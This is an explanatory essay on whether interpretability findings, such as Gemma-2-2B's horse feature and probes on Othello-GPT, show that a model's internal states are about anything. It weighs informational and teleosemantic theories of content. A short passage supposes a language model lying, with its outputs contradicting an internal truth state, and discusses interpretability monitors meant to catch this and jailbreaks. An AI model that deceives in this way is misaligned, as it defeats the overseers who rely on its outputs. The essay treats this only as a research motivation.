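# Whether interpretability findings establish that a model's internal states are about anything

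## What interpretability measures and what aboutness adds

Interpretability research looks inside neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Much of it consists of finding internal states that occur with recognisable topics. For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, has a state that becomes active when the text concerns horses. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing more than 50 million such states, lists it as number 8575 among 16,384 at layer 24. According to Neuronpedia's entry, the state is active on about one token (a word or piece of a word) in a thousand. It directly raises the scores of "horses", "horse", "equine", "rider" and "riding" as the next token.

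The measurements on Gemma show that this state correlates with talk of horses, which is a weaker finding than that the state is about horses. Thoughts, sentences and maps are directed at something else, and philosophers call this property aboutness, or intentionality (a technical term that has little to do with intending). One thing can correlate with another without being about it. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but few people would call a ring a statement about a year. Does the finding show that the state is about horses, and if not, what would?

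### Finding a horse feature

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, which later layers use. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in that space, or some other learned component of activations, that responds to a recognisable property. Single neurons are often poor candidates for features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this led researchers to hypothesise that networks use almost-orthogonal directions, which would let a layer hold more features than it has neurons.

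Researchers who already have a property in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammatical number in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Researchers take sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, train the probe on the activations at one layer, and test it on new sentences. If the probe does well on the new sentences, the activation carries information about number, meaning that learning the activation changes the probability that the subject is plural.

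A sparse autoencoder needs no property in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form, in two steps:

$$s = \sigma(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Ds + c$$

The encoder multiplies the activation *x*, a list of *n* numbers, by learned weights *E*, adds learned offsets *b*, and applies a simple function σ, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is a list *s* of *m* feature strengths, where *m* is much larger than *n*. The decoder rebuilds the activation by weighting each of *m* fixed directions, the columns of *D*, by its feature strength, then adding them together with an offset *c*. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once.

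No term in that objective refers to horses or to anything else outside the network. The word "horses" appears only later, when someone looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label. Another language model now usually does this labeling, and Google PAIR, a research group at Google, calls such a model an autolabeler.

Both methods only observe the network, whereas an intervention changes an activation while the network runs to see what changes downstream. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the model replied by default that it had no feelings or personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" features switched on, it named plundering for treasure as its favourite activity. This shows that the model's output depends on those features, whatever they are about, which a probe could not have shown.

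### Vehicle and content

Machine-learning researchers call nearly all of these things representations. Williams and colleagues point out that they often use the word for any intermediate pattern of activation, whether or not it has a role in encoding anything in particular. In that sense the horse state is a representation simply because it is an activation, so calling it one doesn't show that it is about horses. Philosophers reserve the word for a component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Williams and colleagues suspect that machine-learning researchers chose the word because they assume this stronger sense applies too. That seems right, and it makes it easy to move from one sense to the other without noticing.

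The word "feature" causes a related confusion because it can refer to something inside the network or something in the input. Iwan Williams discusses this in a blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a paper on circuits in image models, Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which places features inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also call a curve detector, which is part of the network, a feature.

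Williams's remedy is the distinction between vehicle and content, taken from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In Gemma, the candidate vehicle is activity along direction 8575, and the candidate content is horses. This distinction separates two research questions that seemed to be one. Whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Which layer holds the dog detector, and whether it is a single neuron or a direction, are questions about the vehicle. A sparse autoencoder supplies many candidate vehicles. Their labels look like measurements but are guesses about content.

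Establishing that a model's internal state is about something, rather than guessing it, would require evidence of three features that tracking lacks. Aboutness runs in one direction, from the state to the thing it is about. It also picks out that thing from the many others that correlate with it, and it allows for error, because a state can misrepresent what it is about.

### Direction

The classic statement of aboutness comes from Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction towards an object". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that later readers have misread the passage. The phrase "intentional inexistence" means existence in the mental act itself, and Brentano did not introduce it to explain thoughts about unicorns and other things that don't exist.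 He wanted a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, and he took the objects of thought to be appearances, a view few philosophers now share. Philosophers have kept the idea of directedness without that view. A thought about a horse is directed at the horse, but the horse is not directed at the thought.

Tracking does point back. Write *F* for "the feature is active" and *H* for "the passage concerns horses", and suppose that *F* makes *H* more probable, so that P(*H*|*F*) > P(*H*). Multiplying both sides by P(*F*) gives

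$$P(H \text{ and } F) > P(H)\,P(F)$$

The inequality P(*H* and *F*) > P(*H*)P(*F*) is symmetric in *H* and *F*, and dividing it by P(*H*) gives P(*F*|*H*) > P(*F*). So if the feature carries information about horse passages, horse passages also carry information about the feature. But no one would conclude that a horse passage is about direction 8575 at layer 24 of Gemma. Nelson Goodman made the same point about resemblance in *Languages of Art* (1968): a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as he resembles it, but he does not represent the portrait.

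Causation gives the relation a direction, because horse passages cause the feature to become active and its activity does not cause those passages. But the person who typed the passage, the tokens and every earlier layer are also among the causes, which leaves many candidates for what the feature is about.

### Selection

Three language models have given the Gemma feature different labels on Neuronpedia: "terms related to wild horse management and equine therapy programs", "horses or equine activities" and "horse, equine, riding". Part of this disagreement is due to thin evidence. If the feature is active throughout when the model is run on racing reports, the wild-horse label is too narrow.

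More text will not so easily show whether a feature represents the animal, the word for the animal, or the likelihood that a horse word comes next, because these occur together in ordinary writing. The evidence from other horse features is mixed. Neuronpedia shows a feature at layer 9 of the same model promoting the French "chevaux" and "Pfer", the beginning of the German word for horse, so that feature cannot be tied only to a single English spelling. It also shows a feature at layer 20 promoting "hoes" alongside the horse words, which seems to reflect spelling more than the animal. In the older model GPT-2, a feature that Neuronpedia lists under mentions of the word "Horse" also promotes "Elephant", "Bunny", "Goat" and "Cobra".

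Some feature entries on Neuronpedia are barely informative. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One feature is labeled "references to horses and horse-related activities or concepts", but its Neuronpedia scores show it promoting "horse" by 0.17, hardly more than "ickness" at 0.15 or "glyph" at 0.14. This is only weak evidence against the label, because the scores cover only a feature's direct effect on the output, and an early-layer state may affect the output mainly through later layers.

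Picking a feature's strongest correlate would not identify what the feature is about either. The network computes the horse feature from the previous layer's activations, so some function of those activations predicts it perfectly, far better than any fact about horses does. Yet no one wants to say that the feature is about the previous layer. Thoughts are more selective than correlations, since someone can think of a horse without thinking of saddles, riders or the word "horse", however regularly these occur together.

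### Error

Philosophers often use smoke to introduce the remaining difference. Smoke means fire, and so does the word "fire", but in a different way. The distinction goes back to Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which uses spots and a bus bell as examples. If a patient does not have measles, the patient's spots do not mean measles. Three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and it is not. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. Smoke has natural meaning, so if a stage machine makes smoke and somebody calls the fire brigade, the mistake is the caller's.

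Grice traced nonnatural meaning to intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce a belief in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. No one utters an activation to an audience, so if communicative intentions were the only source of error, a horse feature could mean horses only as spots mean measles. But the distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning may be less sharp than Grice thought. *Natural meaning for natural language* argues that instruments that display information in conventional symbols blur it. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" does seem to be wrong, even though it has no intentions.

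A correlation cannot be wrong. Suppose the horse feature is active on 95% of horse passages and 1% of the rest. That 1% weakens the correlation but doesn't make it false. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, gives the example of a cow at night that sets off a network's horse activation. The trouble is that the state tracks "horse, or cow at night" without any mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

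A probe's accuracy figure measures how often its output matches the labels researchers gave the texts, so it does not show whether the network's own state is ever in error. Suppose a probe for horses is right 97% of the time. Any one of its misses could occur because the probe reads the activation badly, because the state tracks something slightly different from what the researchers labelled, or because the state really is about horses and the network got this passage wrong. Only the third is misrepresentation, a state whose content does not fit the case at hand, and the accuracy figure is the same whichever explanation holds. Interventions can show that the state also plays a causal role, but on Millière and Buckner's account, decodable information plus a causal role still falls short of a capacity to be correct or incorrect. To establish that capacity, one needs a theory of what the state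 is supposed to be about.

Brain scientists seem no more settled on the matter. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) reports a survey of 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, a large majority of whom agreed that cognition involves representations. One scenario described a brain area that responds to faces but once responded to a house. The neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house. In other scenarios, they accepted that brain areas respond to stimuli and carry information about them, but on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the areas represent the stimuli or are about them. The respondents were volunteers judging brains, so the result does not transfer directly to machine learning, but it shows that researchers can use the word "representation" without having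 decided whether representations can be wrong.

### What depends on the answer

Researchers hope interpretability will reveal deception that a model's outputs hide. Williams and colleagues describe the main strategy, which is to find the internal state that corresponds to what the model takes to be true and compare it with what the model writes. On the usual definition, lying requires saying something one does not believe. If the internal state is about the truth of the claim, and the model uses it as a belief, a mismatch is evidence of a lie. If the state merely correlated with truth in the researchers' test sentences, the mismatch may only mean that the correlation no longer holds. The test scores could be identical in both cases. When Google DeepMind (2024) released the autoencoders that produced the Gemma horse features, it hoped for similar help with hallucinations and with jailbreaks,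 which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Some of these uses may not require aboutness. A smoke alarm needs only natural meaning to work, as long as fires keep producing smoke. How far a monitor on a language model can work the same way depends on what else its builders know about the feature.

Philosophical theories of what makes a state about something fall into four families. Informational theories are the closest to what a probe measures. On these theories, a state is about whatever it reliably carries information about, under conditions meant to rule out stray causes. Teleosemantic theories appeal to function, or what a part is for. A heart that is for pumping blood can fail to pump it, and a state that is for indicating horses could fail in a similar way. Structural theories consider many states together and base their content on a mapping under which relations among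 the states mirror relations among the things mapped. Pragmatic theories tie content to how people explain and use a system. On some versions, content comes entirely from people's interpretation, so the horse feature is about horses because people read it that way, just as they read ink on a map as a coastline.

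## Informational theories: content as reliable correlation

In the simplest informational theory, a state is about horses because horses reliably cause it. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes physical correlation as the most popular starting point for explaining how a purely physical system could represent anything. Correlation is attractive partly because, unlike Grice's nonnatural meaning, it does not depend on intentions, which are themselves about things. A researcher can count how often horses cause a state without knowing what the state means.

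Causation has a direction, and it can also distinguish one thing from others that look the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in such theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, and illustrates his point with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

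The view also fits how scientists already work. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, observe that many neuroscientists follow Hubel and Wiesel (1959) in taking a neuron in early vision to represent whichever stimulus is most likely to make it respond strongly. Researchers do much the same when they label a feature in a language model by reading the texts on which it is most active.

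### From certainty to comparison

Fred Dretske worked the view out in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A state *R* carries the information that *S* is the case, for someone with background knowledge *k*, just when

$$P(S \mid R, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(S \mid k) < 1$$

On Dretske's theory, a state has to make certain something that background knowledge left uncertain. But knowledge is itself about things, so a theory of aboutness cannot take it for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that Dretske therefore had to replace background knowledge with "channel conditions", the physical circumstances that must hold for the signal to be reliable. He also had to narrow the content down, because a state that makes it certain that a horse is present also makes it certain that an animal is present. Roche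 and Sober note in *Disjunction and Distality* that Dretske chose, roughly, the most specific of these facts.

Certainty is a high standard. Artiga and Sebastián doubt that many states in nature guarantee the presence of another, even under fixed background conditions. The definition also makes misrepresentation impossible, because a state that makes *S* certain never occurs without *S*.

A weaker standard removes both difficulties. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a belief has a content whenever the two are positively correlated, then misrepresentation is obviously possible. A feature whose activity raises the probability that a horse is present from 50% to 96% can still be active when no horse is there. But this standard gives states far too many contents. In Artiga and Sebastián's examples,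 activity in the light-sensitive cells of someone's eye raises the probability that it is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open, yet the activity is surely not about the shops.

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) replaces the fixed standard with a comparison. In Artiga and Sebastián's restatement, state *R* represents *S* just when

$$P(R \mid S) > P(R \mid S') \quad \text{for every other candidate } S'$$

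$$P(S \mid R) > P(S \mid R') \quad \text{for every other state } R'$$

Suppose dogs, wolves and fat cats all sometimes trigger a group of neurons. The group represents dogs only if dogs trigger it more reliably than wolves or cats do. Its activity must also be better evidence of a dog than any other internal state is, which rules out a group that responds to mammals in general.

On this view, errors are ordinary noise in a system that sorts things into categories, and they don't require a malfunction. They can even be more common than correct responses. Suppose a nervous animal is in danger at one moment in a hundred, and its alarm state occurs in 90% of dangerous moments and 10% of safe ones. Eleven in twelve alarms are then false, but the state still represents danger because danger triggers it more reliably than anything else does.

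In his *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), Usher argues that a state's content depends on what the state responds to now, whatever its past. He cites experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to sort them by a different property. Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals, and Usher concludes that they then represented long-legged animals. This view would suit interpretability researchers, who can measure how a feature responds today but often know little about how it arose.

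### The argument that nothing bars language models

If an informational theory is right, showing that language models represent things takes little further argument. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that if a probe can almost always detect from a model's activations whether a cat is present, those activations carry information about cats. They conclude that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

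Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes on the model's activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. This correlation is not reliable enough to meet Dretske's requirement of certainty, but it easily meets the requirements of weaker informational theories.

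The inference seems sound. None of the definitions mentions eyes, a body or an evolutionary history, so lacking these cannot count against a language model. But the definitions don't exclude thermometers or tree stumps either. Artiga and Sebastián object that every state with causes carries information about them, so carrying information cannot distinguish representations from everything else. Goldstein and Levinstein treat it as only one of five conditions and argue that language models meet them all. They leave open exactly what in the world the models represent, which is the question informational theories have the most difficulty answering.

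### A thousand images

A hypothetical test set for an image model has 1,000 images, of which 500 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 480 show other things. One of the model's features is active on 480 of the horse images, all 20 of the cow images and no others. Most people would say that the feature means "horse" and that the model mistakes cows for horses at night.

Information theorists usually measure how much two variables tell us about each other by their mutual information. Write *F* for whether the feature is active and *C* for whether a candidate content is true of the image. Then

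$$I(F;C) = \sum_{f,c} P(f,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(f,c)}{P(f)\,P(c)}$$

The sum covers the four combinations of active or inactive with true or false. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This feature is active on exactly half the images, so nothing can share more than 1 bit of information with it.

For "horse" (*H*), the combinations active-and-horse and inactive-and-no-horse each have probability 0.48. The 20 missed horses and the 20 cows each have probability 0.02.

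$$I(F;H) = 2 \times 0.48\,\log_2\frac{0.48}{0.5 \times 0.5} + 2 \times 0.02\,\log_2\frac{0.02}{0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.90 - 0.15 \approx 0.76$$

The content "horse or cow at night" (*D*) is true of 520 images. The feature is never active when this content is false, so one combination of feature activity and truth has no images.

$$I(F;D) = 0.50\,\log_2\frac{0.50}{0.50 \times 0.52} + 0.02\,\log_2\frac{0.02}{0.50 \times 0.52} + 0.48\,\log_2\frac{0.48}{0.50 \times 0.48}$$

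$$\approx 0.47 - 0.07 + 0.48 = 0.88$$

The disjunctive content scores 0.12 bits higher. If the feature has that content, all 500 of its activations are correct, including those caused by cows.

Like probability-raising, mutual information is symmetric, because swapping *F* and *C* leaves the formula unchanged. The feature and the horses each carry 0.76 bits of information about the other.

Other measures give different rankings on the same images.

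| Candidate content | P(content given feature active) | P(feature active given content) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.76 bits |
| Cow at night | 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.02 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 1.00 | 0.962 | 0.88 bits |

Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem in 1984, argued that a state always correlates better with "*A* or *B*" than with *A* alone, so if correlation determines content, apparent mistakes count as correct responses to a wider content. Roche and Sober point out that by "correlation" Fodor meant the probability of the content given the state, which is shown in the left-hand column of figures. That probability can never be lower for "*A* or *B*" than for *A*, whatever the data, so a theory that relies on it cannot avoid the disjunction problem.

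Mutual information is less vulnerable to this problem. If the feature had been active on only 2 of the 20 cows, "horse" would have scored 0.86 bits and the disjunction 0.80, so the 2 cows would count as mistakes. "Horse" scores higher for up to 7 cows, and the disjunction scores higher from 8. So a theory based on mutual information does allow error, as long as the error is fairly rare. But it also implies that a network could stop making mistakes about cows by confusing enough of them with horses, which can't be right.

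Usher's comparison does worse here. It requires the content to be what triggers the feature most reliably, and cows at night trigger it every time. "Horse" therefore fails, and if "cow at night" were the content, 480 of the 500 activations would be errors. He could reply that "cow at night" is not a proper kind of thing. Robert Rupert restricts a similar theory to natural kinds, such as species, which would make "cow" the rival to "horse". If the other images included just one daytime cow, and it did not activate the feature, "horse" would be ahead by 96% to 95%. But the restriction would rule out many other contents. Goldstein and Levinstein mention features for code errors and deceptive behaviour in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and neither is a natural kind in any ordinary sense.

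Real species can cause the same problem. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. A predator's "bee" state may respond to droneflies as readily as to bees, or more readily if bees evolve to look less like their imitators. On Usher's theory, the state could then represent droneflies, which would not explain why predators avoid the insects that trigger it. Artiga and Sebastián also object that only one state can be the best evidence of any given thing, so no two states could have the same content. At most one of the horse features at layers 9, 20 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B could then mean horses.

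### Causes that are too close

Some pattern of pixels scores higher than the disjunction. It is present in exactly the 500 images on which this feature is active, so it shares the full 1 bit with the feature, just as some function of the previous layer predicts Gemma's horse feature perfectly. The theory therefore assigns the feature a content that is too close to it, the pixel pattern instead of the horse. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

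The difficulty is general. Let *X* be the presence of a horse and *L* the look that a horse gives to an image, and suppose that once the look is fixed, the horse itself makes no further difference to the feature. Then

$$P(F \mid X) = P(F \mid L)\,P(L \mid X) + P(F \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the feature's probability with the look and without it. Since the look makes the feature more likely, and horses do not always produce the look, the average is lower than *P*(*F*|*L*). The look therefore triggers the feature more reliably than the horse does.

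Roche and Sober tested eight theories built only from probabilities and causes, together with 240 combinations of them. Some could get the disjunction problem right and some the distality problem, but none could get both right. They did find a formula that can get both right by squaring each probability before comparing them, but they consider it strange, and it fails if the horses and the cows each raise the probability of the state, as they do in the example above. They still think the programme deserves more work. In *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, Weissglass (2020) claims an information-theoretic solution to the disjunction problem.

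### Learning periods and ideal conditions

Dretske knew that his 1981 definition did not allow for error, so he applied it only to a learning period. While a creature is learning to recognise horses, a teacher makes sure that an internal state occurs only with horses, and this fixes the state's content. If something else triggers the state later, the creature has mistaken it for a horse.

Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends, since children go on using words rightly and wrongly for a long time. This matters less for a neural network, because its developers know when they stopped changing the weights, though many models go through several rounds of training. Another of his objections applies much better to networks. If a cow at night had appeared just before the lesson ended, it would have triggered the state too. The pupil has therefore learned "horse or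 cow at night" just as well as "horse", and only the teacher's intention makes "horse" the right answer. A researcher could test this in a network by running images of cows at night through a copy saved shortly before training ended, and would probably find the feature active on them.

A language model also has no teacher in Dretske's sense. Its developers train it to predict an enormous body of text, without removing every passage that might wrongly activate a horse feature. The people who label an image classifier's training images are teachers of a sort. But if their labels make a feature mean "horse", its content derives from their intentions, which informational theories were meant to avoid. Dretske later used function to explain content instead.

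A related repair counts only the correlation that holds under ideal or normal conditions. Twelve rings mean that a tree was twelve years old only if the weather was normal, since a very bad year may leave no ring. In the example, suppose the 20 images of cows that activate the feature are the only ones taken at night, and that only daylight counts as normal. In the 980 daytime images, the feature is active 480 times, always on a horse. The probability of a horse when the feature is active is then 1, as Dretske required, and the activations on cows at night count as mistakes.

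Fodor found two gaps in this account. First, "horse in daylight" also has a probability of 1 under those conditions and is more specific than "horse", so it seems to be the content under Dretske's own rule. Second, even if the feature means "horse" by day, we still need an explanation of why it keeps that meaning at night, when it could mean "horse or cow". The ideal-conditions theorist also needs a reason for choosing certain conditions as ideal that does not depend on already knowing the content. Daylight seems the obvious choice because people already assume that the feature is for horses, but it would be the wrong choice for an image model trained on footage from night-time security cameras.

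### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, does not rely on counting or on special conditions. Cows trigger the state only because horses do, whereas horses would trigger it even if cows did not. Applied to the image feature, his theory is that it means "horse" if

1. it is a law that horses cause the feature to be active;
2. whenever anything else causes it to be active, that link depends on the link from horses, and the link from horses does not depend on it;
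3. the dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from horses would break the others at once.

Fodor needed the last condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

In the example, all 20 cows trigger the feature, and on Fodor's theory all 20 activations can still be mistakes. The theory also rules out "horse or cow at night" as the feature's content. If horses stopped triggering the feature, cows would stop too, but horses could go on triggering it after cows had stopped. This is a big advantage over mutual information, because the frequency of the network's errors doesn't affect what counts as an error.

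Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised an objection in 1994. A well-placed electrode could presumably set off almost any brain state, whether or not horses could set it off. Researchers routinely do the same to networks. Google DeepMind, for example, switched on Gemma's pirate features directly. The link from that intervention to the features doesn't depend on any link from pirates to the features. If interventions count as causes, hardly any feature in any network satisfies Fodor's theory. It seems reasonable to exclude causes that bypass the network's input, but Fodor would need a reason for the exclusion that doesn't appeal to meaning.

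Things that look alike pose a different problem for Fodor's theory. People once could not tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart and called both jade. If jadeite stopped triggering someone's "jade" state, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa. Each link depends on the other, so on Fodor's theory the state can mean neither jadeite nor nephrite. It cannot mean jade either, since breaking the link from either mineral would also break the link from jade.

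Several critics also suspect the theory of being circular. It says that cows trigger the state only because horses do, and the natural explanation, that the network mistakes cows for horses, assumes that the state already means "horse". An image model may offer a better explanation, since cows at night might activate the feature through detectors for legs and long heads that feed into it because they help it respond to horses. Researchers could look for such a route without knowing what the feature means.

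### Testing asymmetric dependence in a network

To test Fodor's theory, an experimenter would have to break each link in a separate copy of the image model and see whether the other link survives. In the first copy, the experimenter would change the weights as little as possible until horses no longer activate the feature, without using any pictures of cows, and then show it cows at night. In the second, the experimenter would do the reverse, removing the response to cows at night and then showing it horses. If the feature means "horse", cows at night should fail to activate it in the first copy, but horses should still activate it in the second.

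The result would depend heavily on how the experimenter broke the links. Deleting the feature removes its response to horses, but it trivially removes the response to cows too. Adding a small circuit that suppresses the feature whenever a mane is visible would also remove much of the response to horses, but leave the response to cows intact. Fodor wrote about laws, and his three conditions don't determine which change to the weights counts as breaking one. Choosing the smallest change is sensible, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures the distance between two networks. An experimenter could make many different changes and report how often the response to cows disappeared, but that would give a degree of dependence, whereas Fodor's condition either holds or does not.

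Retraining the model from scratch without any horses looks simpler but would test for a different kind of dependence. If the new model never responded to cows at night, that would show that the original model's response to them had developed because of the horses. Fodor excluded dependence over time, such as that of a dog's response to Pavlov's bell on the earlier pairing of the bell with food.

An experiment on the distality problem would be much easier to run, and its result would probably be unwelcome to Fodor. The experimenter would edit the pictures so that the horses no longer look like horses, and leave the network unchanged. The feature would presumably stop responding to the horses but still respond to anything that has the old look, such as a statue. Its link to horses would therefore depend on its link to the look, and not the reverse, so Fodor's theory would imply that the feature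 is about the look rather than about horses. Fodor discussed this difficulty himself. Horses also have many looks, such as from the side, from the front or in a drawing, and breaking the feature's link to one leaves its links to the others in place. There may then be no basic link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory would assign the feature no content.

There appears to be no published test of asymmetric dependence in a neural network. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) comes closest, but it bases its tests on a different part of Fodor's work, his theory that concepts are symbols that combine into more complex ones. The networks were consistent with many of the theory's predictions, but the tests did not demonstrate a causal connection between a network's representations of simple concepts and its representations of the concepts composed from them.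 The paper leaves open whether this reflects the networks themselves or the limits of the tools for analysing them. Better ways of manipulating internal representations might settle that question, and a test of asymmetric dependence would need them too.

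## Teleosemantic theories: content as what a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are reliable, and a doctor can learn a lot from the noise, but most people would say that the heart is for pumping blood, not for making noise. The usual explanation is that animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants with the same kind of heart, whereas the noise didn't help and persisted only because pumping causes it. On this account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. Philosophers call this a selected function, and Karen Neander gave an influential definition of it for physiology in 1991.

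Selected functions allow for malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because the function depends on what ancestral hearts did, not on what this one can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view that a part's function is some subset of its present causal powers. A stopped heart has lost the power to pump, so on that view it no longer has the function of pumping and can't fail at it. Failure, in this nonmoral sense, means only that the part isn't doing what helped its type survive, so a theory of content can use the notion without assuming anything about meaning.

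According to teleosemantic theories, a state is in error when it fails to perform the function it was selected for. Suppose the feature in the thousand-image example is for responding to horses. Its activity on the 20 cows at night is then an error, and would still be one if there were 200. A theory based on mutual information would count its responses to the cows as correct.

The approach dates from the mid-1980s, when Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the works that *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* calls ground-breaking. Its defenders agree that a state's function determines its content but disagree about which function does, and they often use a frog as their example. Frogs flick their tongues at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies. When one passes, it causes a state in the frog's visual system that triggers the tongue. That state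 could be about flies, food, or small, dark, moving things.

### Functions of responding

Fred Dretske turned to functions after his appeal to a learning period faced problems. From 1986, including in a 1988 book, he held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his terms, a state indicates whatever it makes certain, and it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

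He also saw a difficulty, which some ocean bacteria illustrate. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them upward, where they die. If the magnets are for indicating oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is, but if they are for indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Natural selection favoured both functions, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. This is the distality problem again, and it also arises for the frog's state.

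Dretske first answered that a creature can represent a thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of closer causes would cover them all. This condition would deny content to innate perception, and by 1988 he seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. He still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Neander solved the problem differently. On her theory, a state *R* in a perceptual system represents *C* if

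1. selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*; and
2. where selection also favoured responding to something closer, such as the light that *C* reflects, it did so because responding to the light was a means of responding to *C*, and not the reverse.

Neander uses "responding" to mean being caused to do something. A frog's eye can't detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured frogs for detecting it. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that snaps at a passing pellet has represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. An example of misrepresentation would instead be a frog with brain damage that tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

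### Functions of guiding

Millikan and Papineau give more weight to what happens after the state occurs. Millikan treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only when danger is nearby, so the splash means danger at that place and time. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as the frog's visual system and the mechanisms that control its tongue.

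Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general schema. If a consumer responds to *R* with behaviour *B*, and the consumer is for achieving an end *E*, then *R* represents the condition *C* under which *B* brings about *E*. For the frog, *B* is the flick of the tongue, *E* is getting fed, and *C* is that there is food where the tongue strikes. On this theory, when a pellet triggers *R*, the frog misrepresents it as food.

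The schema explains how errors can outnumber correct responses. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls, because a wasted glance does far less harm than a missed eagle. Looking up at a cloud does the monkeys no good, so even frequent calls caused by clouds did nothing to preserve the system. Usher's theory also allows errors to outnumber correct responses, but only if danger is the most reliable trigger of the alarm, a condition that Papineau doesn't need.

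Critics object that such theories describe what the consumer needs instead of what the animal perceives. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of predators, even though a kimu might never have seen a predator and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since otherwise no tortoise could represent food as nourishing.

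A state's consumers can be other processing mechanisms as well as muscles. Papineau points out that an edge detector in the visual system sends its output to mechanisms that build up representations of whole objects. Those mechanisms use the output in ways that suit edges, so the detector represents edges. A feature in a neural network is similar, since its consumers are mostly later layers.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account does not require a clean division into producer and consumer, so it is easier to apply to networks, where many components feed many others. Shea begins with an outcome that a system achieves across a range of inputs and circumstances. The outcome must have been stabilised by evolution, by learning or by its contribution to the system's survival, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. Content comes from whichever relations between internal states and the world,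 often correlations, explain how the system achieves the outcome. The frog's state correlates with both dark specks and food. If the stabilised outcome is getting fed, the correlation with food is the one that explains the frog's success, so Shea's account seems to agree with Millikan's here.

"Fly" also has supporters. Manolo Martínez argues that the state represents the natural kind that explains why small, dark, moving things are so often nutritious. The theories therefore disagree about what counts as a mistake.

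| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Passing pellet | Edible beetle | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Millikan, Papineau, Shea | Food | Error | Correct | Error |
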